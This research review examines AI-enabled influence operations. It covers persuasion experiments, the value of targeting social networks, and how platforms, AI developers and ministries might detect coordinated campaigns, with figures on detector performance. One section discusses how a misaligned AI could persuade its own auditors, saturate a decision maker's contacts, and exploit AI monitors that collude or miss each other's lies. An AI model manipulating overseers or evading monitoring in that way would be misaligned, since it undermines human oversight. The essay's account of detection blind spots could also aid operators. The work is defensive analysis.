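The latest models out-persuade champion debaters in experiments, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use similar models. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that we should therefore see AI persuasion working in the real world, but that there is no evidence of it.

This is good evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because hardly anybody measures them. If a campaign changed a few thousand minds in a national electorate, the change would be smaller than ordinary polling error.

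The Russian accounts of 2016 and the networks of 2020 also worked mostly by posting messages, whereas AI's advantage over people appears in conversation and vanishes when the AI has to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Their failure to shift opinion is therefore weak evidence of how much a conversational system could influence someone who talks to it. It is better evidence that getting people's attention is hard, and a more capable model doesn't obviously solve that problem. An assistant that people use every day would already have their attention.

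### An estimate of what network knowledge adds

The findings so far allow a rough estimate of how much a campaign gains from knowing the network. Direct persuasion is the number of people reached, times the change per person, times the share of that change that persists. The total also includes onward persuasion.

Suppose an operator shows an advertisement like Chen and colleagues' to a million American adults. At their response rate, 8,845 people would have a conversation. In their first experiment, support for the policy under discussion rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 points five weeks later. A 5-point rise among 8,845 people would mean about 442 people were still persuaded after five weeks.

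The estimate of onward spread assumes that each convert wins over 0.48 others, the figure worked out earlier from the experiments on human persuaders, and that those people persuade others at the same rate. Without targeting, the 442 original converts would add 442 × 0.48 ÷ (1 − 0.48), or 408 people. The targeting gain, *g*, is the ratio of the number of people a chosen convert wins over to the number a randomly chosen convert wins over. Only *g* varies in the table.

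| Basis for the targeting gain | *g* | Persuaded directly | Persuaded by others | Total | Share of total due to targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No targeting | 1 | 442 | 408 | 850 | 0% |
| Nominated friends in Honduras, by how often villagers named them | 1.4 | 442 | 571 | 1,013 | 16% |
| Extra calls in the Indian raffle when a gossip was among the seeds | 1.65 | 442 | 673 | 1,115 | 24% |
| Hubs in Honduras, by how often villagers named them | 2.2 | 442 | 898 | 1,340 | 37% |

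Even in the most generous case, an operator who knew nothing about the network would still achieve more than 60 per cent of the total. The Honduran rows are calculated as if a person named by twice as many people will persuade twice as many, although hubs in that trial spread vitamins less well than random villagers did. The assumed rate of onward persuasion is also generous. If each convert won over only 0.1 others, a gain of 2.2 would raise the total by 12 per cent. By contrast, doubling the share of people who talk to the chatbot, from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, would double every total in the table.

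The estimate leaves out complex contagion. If people change their minds only after several of their contacts have, scattered converts would persuade almost nobody, and an operator who could place converts close together might gain much more than the table shows. The estimate also counts people who support a policy statement. Chen and colleagues call these "votes", but many people support a policy and vote for a candidate who opposes it.

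For an operator who wants to reach one senator, by contrast, nearly all of the effect depends on knowing the network. If the million people are a random selection from about 260 million adults, any particular aide to that senator has roughly a one in 29,000 chance of having the conversation. Somebody who knows the aide's name can write to them directly. The knowledge required is a short list of names that may well be public.

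### What developers and regulators test

The European Union's code of practice requires providers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Chen and colleagues cite many works, including the International AI Safety Report of 2025, for the warning that language models could undermine democracy, for example by manipulating public opinion. The published tests are much narrower than these concerns.

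Many of these risk assessments measure persuasion, which differs from manipulation. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia et al., 2025) defines persuasion as giving someone reasons or information, and manipulation as influence that often works through deception or without the person's awareness. A model could do well on a persuasion test by presenting sound evidence, while one that did badly could still mislead an official by leaving a fact out of a summary.

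OpenAI rated political persuasion a "medium risk" for its 2024 model o1. Chen and colleagues object that the rating was based mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were, which rarely matches how much the messages change minds. They credit Anthropic with measuring actual changes in opinion, but find parts of its study design unclear.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested succeeded more than half the time in persuading a simulated voter to take a chosen position, and that some small models were among the best. The voter was another language model, and such models can be far easier or harder to persuade than people. The 50 per cent mark may also be less alarming than it sounds, because the test picked the position at random. If success meant only that the voter's final answer matched that position, a voter who ignored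 the conversation would have counted as persuaded about half the time.

Tests of whole campaigns are rarer and have mostly been run in simulations. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI-enabled operations on synthetic platforms, much as Orlando's team had. There is little doubt now that agents can run a campaign, since those that Frenkel and colleagues describe handled every stage of one. But this does not show how much better it went than a campaign with human staff. Anthropic tries to judge this in its misuse report by estimating "uplift", the additional harm an operator causes with AI compared with working without it, in speed, scale and depth. For influence operations, the comparison would require knowing how much harm the operation did.

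### An AI system with its own aims

Much of the sceptical case depends on the operator being an outsider who has to compete for attention. An AI system that pursued its own aims would often already have an audience. In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Some of those people work for governments and AI companies, and the researchers warn that a misaligned system could try to persuade the people who audit it.

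*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends this to the target's social network. A powerful system could influence a decision maker's close allies, constituents and social media feed at the same time, until nearly everything that person heard supported the same conclusion. According to the essay, the truth probably would not win out, because people have a poor record of changing their minds when many trusted or intelligent people around them believe something. This would use the social reinforcement behind complex contagion to persuade one person. The system would need to be in contact with most of the people around the target, which is plausible only if they all rely on the same model or on several models that cooperate.

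The experiments show that current models have some of the necessary ability. In the last of the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. A system that can't act in the world could use the same skill to get people to act for it, a possibility that Tadepalli also raises. But researchers told the model what to argue for in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a model would adopt a political aim by itself or hide one.

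Cases of AI models influencing people's writing without being instructed to are better documented. The models Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted the stance of people's posts when asked only to improve them. Nothing suggests that those models were pursuing a goal, and a consistent bias from training would produce the same pattern. An investigator who found that a model had given slanted advice to a ministry would have trouble telling which of the two was the cause.

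One safeguard is to have a second AI system check the first. The essay on misaligned AI argues that even if the two don't collude, the outcome depends on how well debate between AI systems brings out the truth, and neither may be able to catch the other's lies. For example, only someone with another record of a private meeting can check a summary of it.

Repeated use could also increase an AI system's influence. The effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months, but an assistant that an official consults every morning could renew it. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but their experiments, like most others, measured the effect of one conversation between a user and a chatbot with no prior relationship.

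## Tests of monitoring and detection

Suppose an operator wants a ministry to drop a regulation and uses a language model to run 20 fake accounts that befriend the minister's advisers. The platform, the AI developer and the ministry could each notice part of this attempt at network targeting.

| Observer | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | New accounts that all contact the same few people | Emails, phone calls, meetings and activity on other platforms |
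| AI developer | Requests for a list of advisers and for messages to each of them | Everything, if the operator runs an openly available model on its own computers |
| Ministry | Several advisers hearing the same argument from strangers | Approaches through advisers' friends or private accounts |

Nearly all the published tests concern platforms, probably because public posts are the easiest data for researchers to get.

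### How coordination detection works

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that later detectors have followed. They assume that genuine users act fairly independently, so accounts that behave alike to a surprising degree may be working together. An investigator using the method will:

1. choose a trace of behaviour that an operation might leave, such as the links, images or hashtags an account posts, or the times at which it posts;
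2. connect each account to its traces, leaving out accounts with too little activity to judge;
3. score how similar each pair of accounts is, often giving less weight to traces that many people share;
4. keep only the highest scores, which leaves a network of suspiciously similar accounts;
5. pick out the clusters in this network and inspect them by hand.

One common score divides the number of traces two accounts share by the number of different traces they have between them. Suppose account K posts links 1, 2, 3 and 4, account L posts links 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account M posts links 1, 6, 7 and 8. K and L share three of five different links, so their score is 0.6. M shares one of seven with each of them, so its score with each is about 0.14. If the investigator keeps only scores above 0.5, K and L form a cluster. M is excluded, and the link it shares with them may only be a popular story.

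A stricter cut-off usually raises precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation, but lowers recall, the share of an operation's accounts that the detector flags. Pacheco and colleagues set strict cut-offs to favour precision. In Twitter data on the 2019 Hong Kong protests, for example, they kept the top 1 per cent of image-similarity scores and found 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

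They also ran a bot detector on the accounts in three of their case studies. In two, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a search for bots would miss many coordinated campaigns.

### Campaigns written by language models

Similarity scores work well on operations that repeat themselves. If each account has its own wording and habits, fewer traces match, and the scores fall towards those of ordinary users who follow the same news. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted their timing and language to resemble genuine communities. But accounts in the same campaign must still share a message or a target.

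In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much such variety weakens detection. Nobody knows for certain which real Telegram channels are coordinated, so they had a language model write artificial campaigns about invented organisations and rumours. They added these to real data from up to 195 public channels, collected during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025, without posting anything to Telegram. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted the campaign's story.

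The table shows each detector's AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for predicted co-author ties, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector compares | AUC if the campaign left this trace | AUC if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Time of posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than guessing |

Another detector compared the meaning of posts, regardless of their wording or language. It had an AUC of 1.00 on every campaign in which each channel published four promotional posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

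Quieter campaigns, with one promotional post per channel a day and vaguer stories, were much harder to find. The AUC was still 0.94 when channels paraphrased the same text, and 0.87 when each channel restated the claim in its own style. But here too, a high AUC did not guarantee a useful list. The ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious included, on average, only one from the paraphrased campaign and 0.3 from the campaign with distinct styles, while ten channels picked at random would include about 0.5 campaign channels.

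The detector could catch eight of the ten channels in the campaign with distinct styles only by also flagging 16.6 per cent of the 195 genuine channels, which is about 32 false alarms.

A mass campaign that posts less will usually reach fewer people, but an operation that only needs to win over a few advisers would lose much less by limiting its activity.

Real campaigns may also be harder to detect than the artificial ones. One model wrote all the cover posts from the same day's news headlines, which may have made the campaign channels unusually alike.

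Antonakaki and Ioannidis then ran campaigns inside a simulation in which a language model also wrote the genuine channels' posts. The detector that compared the meaning of posts did little better than guessing (AUC 0.57 to 0.61), mostly because the simulated genuine channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones. This is a problem for Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to test detectors on simulated swarms, since a detector could fail in simulation and still work on a real platform. The result also suggests that campaigns will be harder to spot if more genuine users let language models write their posts.

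Some genuine channels in the simulation repeated a campaign's story after seeing it. In each of two runs, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 that did, compared with just over half of all genuine channels. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the detector performed badly overall. But it points to a serious problem for detecting network targeting, because similarity alone can't distinguish the people an operator has persuaded from the accounts it controls.

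### Detecting accounts by what they do

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared detectors based on users' posts with detectors based only on their actions. The study covered 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The action-based detectors modelled how each user chose between starting a thread, commenting, replying and waiting.

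The best of these detectors scored 91.4 per cent on macro-F1 using an account's first three actions, while the text-based detector scored 74.2 per cent. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to operation accounts and genuine ones. With full histories, the scores were 94.9 and 91.2 per cent respectively. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads, while genuine newcomers more often replied to existing ones.

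These accounts date from 2015 to 2018, so the result may not carry over to accounts run by AI agents. Performance fell only gradually when Schneider and colleagues replaced some actions with random ones, but an operator trying to avoid detection would imitate ordinary users rather than act at random.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied adaptive bots using data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built platform. The experiment included 80 bots and 225 human participants, 86 of whom were active. The software controlling the bots used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) instead of a language model. It received rewards for gaining human followers and changing opinions, and penalties when a detector caught its accounts. Its inputs included each account's centrality, so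 it could use a form of network targeting.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The most precise existing detector | 56% | 60% |
| Participants' reports | 67% | 51% |
| Reports combined with detectors retrained on this experiment | 87% | 68% |

People and software mostly flagged different accounts, which helps explain why combining them worked. However, the researchers gave more weight to reports from participants who had been more accurate, which a platform could do only if it already knew some of the answers. Without that weighting, the reports' precision was 57.5 per cent. A platform also couldn't retrain its detectors on a campaign until it had caught part of that campaign.

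The precision figures would be much lower on a real platform. One detector in the study labelled every account a bot and was right 51 per cent of the time, so about half the accounts in the comparison must have been bots. With that mix, a precision of 87 per cent and a recall of 68 per cent imply that the combined method wrongly flagged about one genuine account in ten. If only 5 per cent of accounts were bots, its precision would be about 25 per cent.

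Results on detecting bots that use language models are mixed. *AgentRob* (2026) cites a finding that such bots reduce detectors' performance by 30 per cent, though detectors built on fine-tuned language models can outperform older ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) estimates that enhancing detectors with language models improves recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, but calls the evidence preliminary.

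### Why rare operations produce mostly false alarms

Raising a detector's recall helps less than it seems to, because genuine accounts vastly outnumber those in an operation. Suppose an operation controls 10,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those 10,000. The detector's precision then depends almost entirely on how often it flags genuine accounts by mistake.

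| Share of genuine accounts flagged | Operation accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,999 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent would increase precision only from 8 to 9 per cent. At ten minutes per flagged account, staff would need about 18,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) points out that most earlier research assumed coordinated accounts make up a much larger share of the total than they usually do.

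False accounts of all kinds are far more common than those used in influence operations. They made up roughly 5 per cent of Facebook's monthly active users in 2019, according to *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020). At that prevalence, a detector for any false account with 90 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would have a precision of 98 per cent. A platform could therefore be very good at removing spam and scam accounts but still have trouble identifying influence operations.

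An operation aimed at one ministry is rarer still. If it has 20 accounts, even a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent gives 1,000 false alarms for 18 correct flags. Suppose the platform instead checks only the 5,000 accounts that recently contacted the ministry's staff, including all 20 of the operator's. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would then give about five false alarms for the same 18 correct flags. In this example, starting the search from likely targets helps much more than cutting the detector's false-alarm rate a hundredfold.

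### Signals of targeting itself

An operator can vary what its accounts say, but accounts meant to reach a minister must approach the minister or people with access to the minister. If an unusual number of unrelated accounts approached one person's contacts, that would therefore be a direct sign of network targeting. There seems to be no published test of this signal.

The closest tests use Facebook friend requests to detect false accounts. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg noticed that some users receive a disproportionate share of false accounts' requests. Each request multiplies the odds that the sender is false by *r<sub>F</sub>*/*r<sub>G</sub>*, where *r<sub>F</sub>* is the chance that a false account sends a given request to that user and *r<sub>G</sub>* is the same chance for a genuine account. Suppose 5 per cent of new accounts are false, or odds of 1 to 19. If an account sends requests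 to three users for whom *r<sub>F</sub>* is three times *r<sub>G</sub>*, the odds rise to 27 to 19, or a 59 per cent chance that the account is false. The method updates the odds in the same way when users accept or reject the request.

The researchers trained this method on three months of Facebook data, then tested it on accounts created in the following week. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, the AUC was 0.91. It fell to 0.80 when the method used only people's responses and ignored whom the account had approached, so the choice of targets helped considerably with detection. The labels came from Facebook's own classifiers, so any fake accounts those classifiers missed would have counted as genuine.

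Breuer, Khosravani and colleagues (2023), in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks*, detected fake accounts with an AUC of about 0.9 from 20 friend requests that an account had sent or received, before anyone had answered them. The median new fake account that eventually befriended a real user had sent or received 29 requests by then, so a platform could often act before the account befriended a real user. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) uses people's refusals of friend requests to help find fake accounts.

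The Facebook methods rely on data about people whom many false accounts have already approached. A minister's private secretary may never have received a request from a false account, so the choice of that person would give the method little information. A convergence detector would have to test whether the same group of strangers had approached several of the minister's contacts more often than expected by chance. The rate expected by chance is hard to define, because journalists, lobbyists and angry constituents may all contact the same advisers after an announcement.

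Researchers could begin with public replies. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses 26 datasets that pair accounts from known operations with ordinary accounts, and cites a study of coordinated replies aimed at influential people. But past operations may contain few examples of skilful targeting. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) found that coordinated accounts were rarely well placed to spread messages and had a negligible effect on other users.

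### Genuine campaigns that look coordinated

Real people also act together. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts posting the same hashtags in the same order, the largest cluster on one day was 404 accounts using a gun-control app that posted messages to Donald Trump on their behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* notes that memes and viral trends can produce similar patterns without any deliberate strategy.

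Tactics aimed at a network's leaders do not prove deception. Blane, Bellutta and Carley (2022), in *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout*, found that both supporters and opponents of vaccination tried to build up their own communities and shrink the other side's. Supporters promoted their own leaders, and opponents tried to undermine those leaders.

Mistakes can also affect some political groups much more than others. On the quiet campaign in which each channel had its own style, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording had nearly the opposite bias on a campaign set during the war between Iran and Israel. It wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels and 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab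 ones. These rates are rough because the sample had only eight Israeli channels. A platform that removed every flagged account could silence one side of a dispute just because its members share the same news sources.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend human review and calculating error rates separately for each political group. Reviewers can correct obvious mistakes, but they may need payment records or shared login details to find out who controls a cluster.

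### What an AI developer can monitor

An AI developer may be able to detect an operation before any message appears in public. Automated classifiers can screen requests for signs of misuse, and investigators can then read suspicious conversations, look for related accounts and ban the users. Requests can reveal intent much more clearly than posts, for example when someone asks for a list of a minister's advisers and then for messages to each of them from a different invented person. But lobbyists, journalists and charities also ask for lists of advisers and tailored letters, so many requests will be ambiguous.

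OpenAI and Anthropic have described operations they caught, but these reports don't show what share of operations a developer detects. A developer could estimate that share by having testers run harmless mock operations without warning its investigators, much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis added artificial campaigns to real data. There seems to be no published test of this kind for network targeting. Even a high detection rate in such a test would not apply to openly available models that operators run themselves, and each developer would see only part of an operation that used several companies' models.

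Privacy is the main objection to closer monitoring. People tell AI assistants about their health, their colleagues and their politics, and a government could demand the monitoring tools to find dissidents. A developer can limit the intrusion by letting staff read only flagged conversations. But because covert operators are rare, most of the flagged conversations may still belong to innocent people.

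The developer or the office using the model could check its work for signs of an aim that nobody gave it by asking for summaries of matched documents that differ only in which side they favour. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a similar comparison to find the bias in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. An office that kept its prompts and the model's answers could repeat such checks later, but it would be storing sensitive material that someone might steal.

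### What a targeted institution can do

Advisers who compare notes may notice that several apparently unconnected strangers have made the same argument to them. A shared log of approaches would make this easier, and could cover phone calls and meetings that no platform records. A ministry could test such a log by having actors approach consenting staff and counting how many of the approaches the staff linked to one another. The log might discourage whistleblowers and constituents who want to speak in confidence, and anyone who stole it would learn who has access to the minister.

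Public lobbying records give outsiders a partial view of the same contacts. American lobbyists' quarterly reports name the chamber of Congress or agency they contacted but not the individual official, whereas Ireland requires lobbyists to name the officials. Naming officials helps journalists notice when several groups approach the same person, but it also shows operators who has access to those officials. Covert operators are unlikely to register, and an adviser's conversation with a friend may not count as lobbying.

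Identity checks can stop simple impersonation. Before answering a reporter or researcher, staff can call that person's organisation on a number they found independently. This would probably have exposed the supposed reporter who emailed Nathan Calvin about a Tennessee AI bill, but not the real researchers whom a false centre recruited for a Russian operation, because they were who they said they were. Strict checks also make it harder for ordinary citizens to reach officials.

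Schroeder and colleagues raise similar objections to requiring people to prove online that they are human. Millions of internet users have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules also endanger dissidents. The researchers suggest letting people verify themselves but post anonymously, which would protect dissidents only if nobody could link their posts to their verification records.

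### Researchers' access to data

Outsiders need data to check what platforms report. *Detecting FIMI* (Margaros, Paparrigopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of freely available investigation tools with law enforcement partners in Greece and Ukraine. Social media analysis and bot-detection tools were the least reliable, because platforms restrict the interfaces these tools use to collect data. The researchers advise investigators to use the tools' results to inform their judgement, not replace it.

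Researchers can use the European Union's Digital Services Act to get better data. Article 40 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks, including risks to elections. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. Platforms may ask the regulator to amend a request that would reveal trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

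Records of friend requests and views would let researchers test convergence detectors properly. The same records could reveal people's private relationships, so a leak could show an operator connections it couldn't see before. Researchers' access to data also depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

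### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence about AI-run operations. Its members would agree on common standards of evidence, give approved researchers secure access to limited data, and combine technical signals with reports from journalists and whistleblowers. An impartial international body could investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify penalties.

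Sharing evidence would help when each organisation has only part of it. In the ministry example, the platform might know that the accounts were linked, the developer might have the requests, and the advisers might have the messages. But governments would disagree about which campaigns count as manipulation, especially if the campaigns benefit their own parties. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that political leaders are among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may resist controls.

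They also want platforms to scan continuously for coordination, submit to public audits, and promptly disclose when they flag an account, with a process for correcting mistakes. Prompt disclosure could do a lot of harm if most flags are wrong. With a precision of 8 per cent, a platform would publicly cast suspicion on about eleven genuine users for every account in an operation. Platforms could avoid much of this harm by waiting for human review, but an operation timed for the week before an election might be over by then.

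An observatory would probably learn much more about public campaigns than about private approaches to officials. A ministry that discovered its advisers had trusted a fake expert might keep quiet, because reporting it would be embarrassing and would require handing over confidential conversations.
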